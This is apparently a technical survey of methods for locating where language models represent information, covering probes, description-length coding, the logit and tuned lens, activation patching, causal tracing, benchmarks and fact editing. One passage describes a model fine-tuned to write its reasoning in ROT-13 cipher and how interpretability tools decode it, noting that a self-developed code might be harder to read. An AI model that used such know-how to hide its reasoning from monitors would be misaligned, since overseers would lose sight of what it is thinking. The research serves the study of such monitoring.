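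A probe's control has to allow the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore includes a control that shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

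### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs, but the receiver also needs the probe.

Their online code includes the cost of the probe without ever sending it. The sender transmits the first block of $t_1$ labels with no probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

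$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 two-way labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. At one layer, the blocks cost 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label, and at another they cost 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The two probes end up equally good, but the totals are 290 and 430 bits, because the second needed more examples to get there. Dividing the 1,000 bits that the labels would cost without a probe by these totals gives compressions of 3.4 and 2.3.

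The alternative is a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, and uses fewer bits for less precise weights. It also prunes the probe during training. At ELMo's layer 1, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and kept 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

The results for the online code, in thousands of bits, separate the real task from the control far better than accuracy does:

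| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy could depend on the probe's random seed, but the code was consistently shorter at layer 1. Selectivity had been higher at layer 2. Layer 2 also looks more selective in bits, since the random tags took 6.2 times as many bits to encode as the real ones there, compared with 5.4 times as many at layer 1. The disagreement is therefore about whether to compare a layer with a control, rather than whether to measure bits or accuracy. For training a detector from few examples, the shorter code at layer 1 is the relevant result.

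Description length also depends somewhat on such choices. On seven tasks in a second experiment, the variational code was always shorter at layer 1, but the online code was shorter at layer 2 for named entities and relations between nouns. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### The same property at different depths

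Fayyaz and colleagues used online codes to compare BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, which are the same size as BERT but were trained on different tasks. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, XLNet predicts words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA detects words that another model has replaced. They report that linguistic information is concentrated earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. Their published layer scores show how much this result depends on the probing task and on how the scores are summarised. The table gives two summaries calculated from those scores, the peak of the compression curve and its centre of mass, on a scale from layer 0 to layer 12.

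| Task | Summary | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | peak | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Named entities | centre of mass | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Coreference | peak | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Coreference | centre of mass | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

For named entities, the peaks of BERT and XLNet are five layers apart, but their centres of mass differ by only half a layer. ELECTRA's peak and centre of mass both come earlier than BERT's, contrary to the general pattern. For coreference, BERT and XLNet peak at the same layer, but XLNet's compression is almost constant from layer 4 to layer 9, so the location of its peak means little. Still, the models' curves clearly differ, and a layer chosen for BERT can be a poor choice for XLNet.

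Fine-tuning a model can also change which layers carry particular information. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found that compression for named entities at its last layer dropped from 10.8 to 5.4. In all three models, the centre of mass usually moved towards earlier layers, mostly because the last layers lost information rather than because the early ones gained any.

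Diera and Scherp's 2026 study covers newer and larger models. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". A linear probe classified the pairs into these five classes using activations averaged over the sentence. A hypernym is a more general word ("animal" for "dog") and a hyponym is a more specific one ("beagle" for "dog"). The table gives the accuracy averaged over all layers, then the accuracy at the best layer.

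| Relation | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.84 |

The best layer is at most 0.09 above the average, so the curves are fairly flat. The peaks moved between models and relations in no consistent order, and their confidence intervals were wide. Diera and Scherp report centres of mass close to 0.5 for every relation in all three models, and take this as a sign that most of the information is in the middle layers. But they calculated the centres from raw accuracies, so a flat curve would also give 0.5.

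How flat accuracy is across layers depends on the wording. On a new sentence, "A occurs with B", the Llama probes' average accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while their peak accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92. The probes transferred well at some layers and badly at others, a difference that did not show up on the original sentences. A probe meant for varied text should therefore be compared across layers on wording it wasn't trained on.

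The probes may also rely partly on the individual words instead of the relation between them. Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each pair, and the labels to match, so a hyponym pair became a hypernym pair. In Llama, accuracy on the hyponym test fell from 0.89 to 0.65, and the best layer often differed between the two orders.

### Reading through the model's own output layer

A language model already has a component that turns activations into words. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it early. It takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

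$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's last normalisation step. This gives a probability for every token at every layer, without labels or training. One can locate a word at the layer where it first becomes the most likely token, or where its probability peaks.

Early layers may represent information along different directions from the last one, and the logit lens then produces nonsense. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for this with a learned affine map at each layer:

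$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. The tuned lens is therefore a probe whose labels are the model's own predictions. At a given layer, it can find information that predicts the output but that the model doesn't use yet.

A property can be readable by a probe long before the logit lens shows it. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows of $W_U$ for two tokens, the lens gives them log-odds of

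$$\log\frac{p_\ell(a)}{p_\ell(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Only the part of the activation along $u_a - u_b$ affects the odds the lens gives between tokens $a$ and $b$. Suppose these tokens are "French" and "German", and layer 10 encodes which of the two languages a sentence is in along a direction perpendicular to $u_a - u_b$. A probe can recover the language perfectly, but this information doesn't change the odds between the two tokens. If layer 20 copies it into the direction of $u_a - u_b$, the lens shows it from that layer on. If predicting the text never requires naming the language, the lens may never show it. A tuned lens could reveal the language at layer 10, but only to the extent that it helps predict the model's final output.

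Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, applied both kinds of reading to an 80-layer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They had fine-tuned it to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The test questions required two intermediate steps, such as identifying Sally Ride and then her home state before naming its capital. While the model wrote in cipher, the logit lens often showed the English word that it was about to encode. The probability of the correct word was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58, at a relative depth of about 0.73.

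For the second reading, Fang and Marks recorded the activations for a concept such as "Sally Ride" in plain text, subtracted those for random words, and measured how similar the result was to the activations during the encoded reasoning. The similarity was most specific to passages about the concept at around layer 20, a relative depth of 0.25. That fits the account above, but the gap of 38 layers isn't a reliable measure of the delay. The lens had to identify the exact next word, while the concept vector only had to respond to the topic of the passage, so the lens could peak later even if both used the same kind of reading. They also note that their light fine-tuning may have left the original model's English representations largely in place, so a model that developed its own code might be harder to read.

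### Measures that need no labels

Other measures summarise the shape of a layer's activations without labels or an output layer. One is the entropy of the variances. If $p_i$ is the share of a layer's variance along its $i$-th principal component, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of directions in use. The participation ratio, introduced with the chance level of CKA, is a similar count that gives more weight to the largest directions. Either number can be plotted against depth to show where a model spreads its inputs over many directions and where it compresses them into few.

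Intrinsic dimension counts how many independent ways the activations vary, even if they follow a curved surface. Points on a circle spread their variance over two directions, but it takes only one number to say where a point is. A common estimator uses distances. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the nearest when $d$ is large. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for these two distances, the estimate from $n$ inputs is

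$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(r_2(i)/r_1(i)\big)}$$

None of these numbers can show where a particular property is represented. In the four-input example, models A and B both have variance shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so both have an entropy of 0.50, equivalent to 1.65 directions. But the direction that separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 has the larger share in A and the smaller share in B. A change in entropy between two layers can help researchers choose where to train probes, but it doesn't show which properties those probes will detect.

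A layer can still carry readable information when its activations vary mostly along a few directions. In the small transformers that Gabriel and colleagues compared, two components dominate the middle layers so heavily that the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of directions, is at most about 2.1. Linear maps between those layers still matched texts far better than chance.

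## Finding a layer by changing activations

Probes can't show which layers affect a model's answer, so researchers use activation patching to test this. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives a prompt that leads to a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
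3. In the patched run, it receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one. Later layers compute from the new value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation matters for the answer.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token position gives a map of each patch's effect. Each patch must be limited to part of the model's state, such as one position in the residual stream or the output of one MLP layer. Restoring the whole residual stream at every position would reproduce the clean output at any layer, because the later layers receive no other input.

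Activation patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives three comparisons based on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language, but may miss where it recalls the location, because both prompts require that step. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where the model selects which fact to recall.

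### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring back the behaviour. One can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, and show that they can find different components of the same circuit (a set of components that together perform a task). Suppose component C reads from A and B and determines the output:

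| How C works | Restoring one clean activation | Inserting one corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | only C has an effect | A, B and C each have an effect |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C each have an effect | only C has an effect |

A model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron to detect the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output isn't enough to recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, since the neuron has already combined the two words, but the head still matters because it supplied "Nobel" to the neuron.

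Inserting activations can understate an attention head's importance, because other heads sometimes partly compensate when an important one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled head appeared to have only about 30% of its normal effect.

### Causal tracing and the choice of measure

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how language models recall facts, restores clean activations. It corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower". Some researchers use the name for any patch that restores a clean activation. To compare prompts, one can express the effect as a share of the damage that the corruption did:

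$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is some measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "Paris" is 0.923 in the clean run, 0.001 in the corrupted run and 0.40 after a patch. The normalised effect is 0.399/0.922, or 0.43.

The result depends on $m$. A common alternative to probability is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the same runs would give these values:

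| Run | Probability of "Paris" | Normalised effect | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.923 | | 2.48 | |
| Corrupted | 0.001 | | −6.91 | |
| Patch at site 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| Patch at site 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.25 |

Site 1 has 44 times the effect of site 2 when measured by probability, but only 2.8 times when measured by logit difference. The probability of the right answer barely changes until its logit is close to those of the top answers, so a map based on probability tends to show large effects at only a few sites.

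Zhang and Nanda found a similar contrast in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by that for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
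|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By probability, the last token clearly dominates. By logit difference, it leads only slightly with replacement and falls behind with noise.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", although two of its attention heads noticeably lower the score for that name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most another 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. They missed one of the two heads because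 it scored −0.022. With logit difference, which has no lower bound, they detected both.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can give false positives. The corrupted run usually assigns a high score to the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model may lower that score and look like a recovery. Checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately reveals this.

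A third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$, and a patch's effect is how much it reduces the divergence. KL divergence increases with any departure from normal behaviour, helpful or harmful, so it can detect components that make the right answer less likely. It also responds to irrelevant changes, such as a shift in probability between two words unrelated to the question.

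### Noise or a different prompt

The two rows for GPT-2 XL differ because the method of corruption also affects which layers appear important. The effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The peak isn't necessarily an error, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement produced the sharper one.

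Zhang and Nanda nevertheless prefer replacement, because noise creates embeddings that did not occur in training. In the "Mary and John" task, the heads that copy the right name gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. With replacement, they attended just as strongly to the other name, which is the right behaviour for the altered prompt. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct them then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after replacement. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. Noise can also remove too little information. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

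### Patching several layers at once

The peak at layer 16 came from patching five neighbouring MLP layers together. Causal tracing often uses such windows because single layers have small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original method, the window's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. A peak from a window is evidence about the group of layers, and the layer at its centre may have little effect alone.

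The measure can create part of this excess. In the invented example, suppose two layers each raise the logit difference by 3.25. Patching either one raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.001 to only about 0.025, but patching both raises it to 0.40, a gain about eight times the sum of the separate gains. The measure can't explain all of the excess, because the effect of patching a window typically exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects by at least 20% across the measures and corruptions tested. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or that the layers jointly perform a step that none can do alone. They recommend trying single layers first.

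### When patching a direction creates an illusion

Patching can be narrower than a layer. If a model stores a property along one direction $v$ (a vector of length one), one can change the activation along $v$ and leave everything else as it was:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\big)\,v$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ comes from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training: it adjusts $v$ until the patch changes the output as intended.

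*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network of three hidden neurons to show that changing activations along a direction can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. From an input $x$, the network computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$. The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

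Let $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two irrelevant neurons, and suppose we patch along $v$ from the input 5 into a run on the input 1. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, so $h$ changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third neuron. Patching the first neuron alone changes nothing downstream, and patching the second alone replaces zero with zero. Patching along $v$ changes the second neuron because the first neuron differs between the two inputs.

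MLP layers offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8 for the "Mary and John" task, in which earlier work had found no significant role for that layer. They tried to make the model treat the two names as if they had swapped places, and measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name:

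| What they patched | MLP hidden neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

An effect of 100% means that the model has no preference between the names on average, and a larger effect means that it prefers the wrong one. In the MLP, changing the activation along the single direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation did not shift the model's preference as intended. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same test. Researchers can run this check on any promising direction they find in an MLP.

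One objection is that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the property and normally cancel out. The algebra allows this, and in the three-neuron network rotating the axes even turns the illusory direction into the genuine one. Patching alone can't determine whether such pairs exist, but Makelov and colleagues consider them implausible in trained transformers, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need one.

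### A benchmark for localisation methods

Researchers need a common test because so many choices affect the result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. Both tracks use the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic with numbers of one or two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The second track also tests facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

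The first track tests methods that find circuits. A method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps a share $k$ of them, replacing the activations that pass through all the others with values from a different prompt. Faithfulness $f(k)$ is the share of the full model's logit difference that survives, measured from a baseline in which everything has been replaced. Two scores summarise it over all sizes:

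$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lowest for circuits that behave like the full model, so outperforming it counts as an error. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, the value one gets if circuits recover nothing until more than half the connections are present. Because the integral over circuit size weights all sizes equally, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections contribute only a tenth of the range, although small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand.

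Patching every connection separately is too slow for large models. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once, multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it. A refined version that averages gradients over several steps was the best method overall, and sometimes beat the exact patching it approximates. On the "Mary and John" task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact patching. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples. More fundamentally, they point out that both methods score each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

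The second track tests whether a method can find a specific variable. In 17 + 25, for instance, a model might store the carried one. The researcher inserts the supposed location of that variable from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is usually the percentage of such interventions that produce the predicted output. These are the averages over layers for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets:

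| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right choice | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons (individual coordinates of an activation vector), although the same training procedure selected both. This is evidence against using autoencoders to isolate variables that a researcher has already specified, but it is less informative about whether they can discover unexpected ones. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the variable, whereas the autoencoders had already been trained.

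The averages also obscure the difference between finding a layer and finding a direction. For the answer letter, patching the whole vector at the best layer works perfectly, so there is no need to find a direction. The other variables share their layer with information that has to stay unchanged, which patching the whole vector would overwrite. For the carried-one variable, even DAS showed only faint signs of success, and the model may not compute such a variable at all.

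*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the rankings of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for the refined attribution patching. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, which gave some of the best CMD scores. But its CMD for Llama on the colour questions was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. There was no clear winner, and the ranking depended on which score was used.

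A fourth team added nonlinear steps to DAS, which raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 84 but left the average for the carried 1 in addition at 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the model doesn't have. Probes that memorise their labels have the same problem, and a high intervention score doesn't rule it out.

### Separating the source from the carrier

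Even if changing a component's activations has a genuine effect, the component may be passing information on rather than producing it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by comparing a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions. The method keeps the input fixed and copies one component's weights, instead of its activations, from the trained version into the base model.

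Suppose training changes an early neuron so that it detects an instruction, and a middle-layer attention head relays the signal. Copying the head's activation from the trained model restores the behaviour because the activation already contains the signal. Copying the neuron's weights also restores it, but copying the head's weights does nothing because training didn't change them.

Text is a poor measure of success here, since following an instruction can take many sentences. Sun and colleagues therefore average the difference between activations with and without the instruction, which gives a direction at a middle-to-late layer. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's activation and this direction, the effect of component $c$ is

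$$E(c) = \text{average of}\ \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to write in capital letters, patching activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had a strong effect in both tests. This is consistent with the neurons producing a signal that the heads then carry.

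As further evidence, Sun and colleagues traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to earlier neurons. On average, weight patching had also found 51% of these neurons for the capital-letter task and 35% across six tasks. Some overlap was likely because the tracing multiplies weight changes by gradients, much like the approximation they use to screen neurons. Exact patching of every neuron took about 25 hours for this model, compared with six seconds for the approximation.

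"Source" here means where the difference between two particular models comes from. An ability that the base model already has won't appear, however important the weights behind it are. The results also cover only the six instructions for which the researchers found a reliable direction.

### Where a model keeps a planned rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, combined probes and patching to study rhyme. They gave a model the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and a line break. The model then wrote a second line, which should end in a word such as "night". It could get the rhyme from "fright" when it needed it, or transfer the rhyme to the line break before writing anything.

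They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, about the average distance to the rhyme. These probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

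Ma and Rui then took activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, inserted them at one layer, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in early layers, then lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Patching the last word did change the rhyme in both models, so the method itself worked. Adding a steering vector instead of copying activations led to the same conclusion for all three models.

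In Gemma, patching individual attention heads at the line break did not show how the rhyme gets there, because no single patch had a measurable effect. Patching together the three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the last word still did almost nothing, but patching the top five, in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme 46% of the time. This resembles the case in which either of two components is enough, since any unpatched head still supplies the original rhyme.

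Ma and Rui ran a stricter test to isolate the route from the last word through the five heads to the line break. They replaced only the last word's activation, recorded the heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into a fresh run. The rhyme changed 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer.

These percentages come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. The difference from the other models is much larger than that uncertainty. But only one model showed the transfer, and smaller Gemma models didn't, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of Gemma's design or training.

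## Where reading and intervening disagree about the layer

Ma and Rui's probes and patches gave matching results for the line break in only one of the three model families. Other studies have also used two methods to locate one property, and the resulting layers can be far apart. The methods sometimes conflict and sometimes measure different things.

### Editing facts in GPT-J

An early sign that methods can disagree about the layer came from comparing two kinds of intervention, causal tracing and fact editing. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model completes a factual prompt with a new, false answer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing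 should work best at that layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction one fact at a time.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, measured the tracing effect at a layer for each fact, and then edited the same layer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

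The tracing effect and the rewrite score correlated at −0.13 at layer 6, and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 averaged a rewrite score of 99%.

In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Nearly all the variance that the layer explains must therefore come from failures at layer 28, and little variance was left for tracing to explain. The wider set of experiments is a fairer test. It covered four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, and tracing added at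 most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of facts.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry the fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, which is plausible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. For example, if layers 5 and 6 each add 3 to the logit difference in favour of "Paris" over "Rome", and layer 12 adds nothing, restoring layer 12 in a tracing experiment has no effect. But an edit that makes layer 12 add −10 brings the total to −4, and the model answers "Rome".

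Hase and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they point out a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on getting the right information at the right depth, so it is surprising that an edit works almost anywhere. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

### A ten-layer gap in syntax

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, a pattern linguists call object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who leaves, which is called subject control. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets only the first sentence right. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of the subject-control questions correctly, while the best probe identified the right person in 90% of the same sentences.

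They then copied activations for the two names and the verb between sentences of the same type. Their measure is how often the copied activations correct the answer when they come from a sentence the model got right, minus how often they do when they come from one it got wrong. The table gives the results for subject-control questions.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Net repair rate there |
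|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning delays by about ten layers the point where the information takes a form the output can use. The evidence for a gap of that size is weak. They started patching at the probe's best layer, so patching could not have peaked earlier than the probe, which partly explains the close match in the base models. Layer 16 in the third row is the probe's best layer for both sentence types together. For subject control alone, the best layer is 19, which reduces the gap to seven layers.

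In the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap may come from comparing single peaks on flat curves. With one choice of probe inputs, accuracy on subject control stays above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25, even for verbs that were not in the probe's training data. The net repair rate is between about 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27, so the two ranges overlap at layers 22 to 25.

The patching results are also unstable. The 14-billion-parameter model got only about five of the 24 subject-control questions wrong, which leaves few answers to repair. At layer 27, where patching worked best for subject control, the net rate for object control was −0.42, meaning that patches from correctly answered sentences did worse than the other patches. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the object-control rate went from −0.35 at layers 22–24 to +0.35 at layer 26. Lu and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned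 models' answers aren't yet fixed in these layers, but the small number of sentences could also explain swings this large.

The failure partly depends on the question format. Lu and colleagues also tried two formats in which they averaged over both orders of the answer options. The 14-billion-parameter model got 94% and 96% of the subject-control items right in those formats, so there is hardly any gap between probe and answer to explain there.

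### Post-training and the positions after the text

Specifying where a transformer carries information requires a token position as well as a layer, because every token has its own residual stream. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows why the position matters. The study asked six base models and their post-trained versions (trained further to act as assistants) whether German texts came from a human or an AI. It measured performance with $d'$, roughly the number of standard deviations between a judge's scores for the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the judge ranks the texts the wrong way round.

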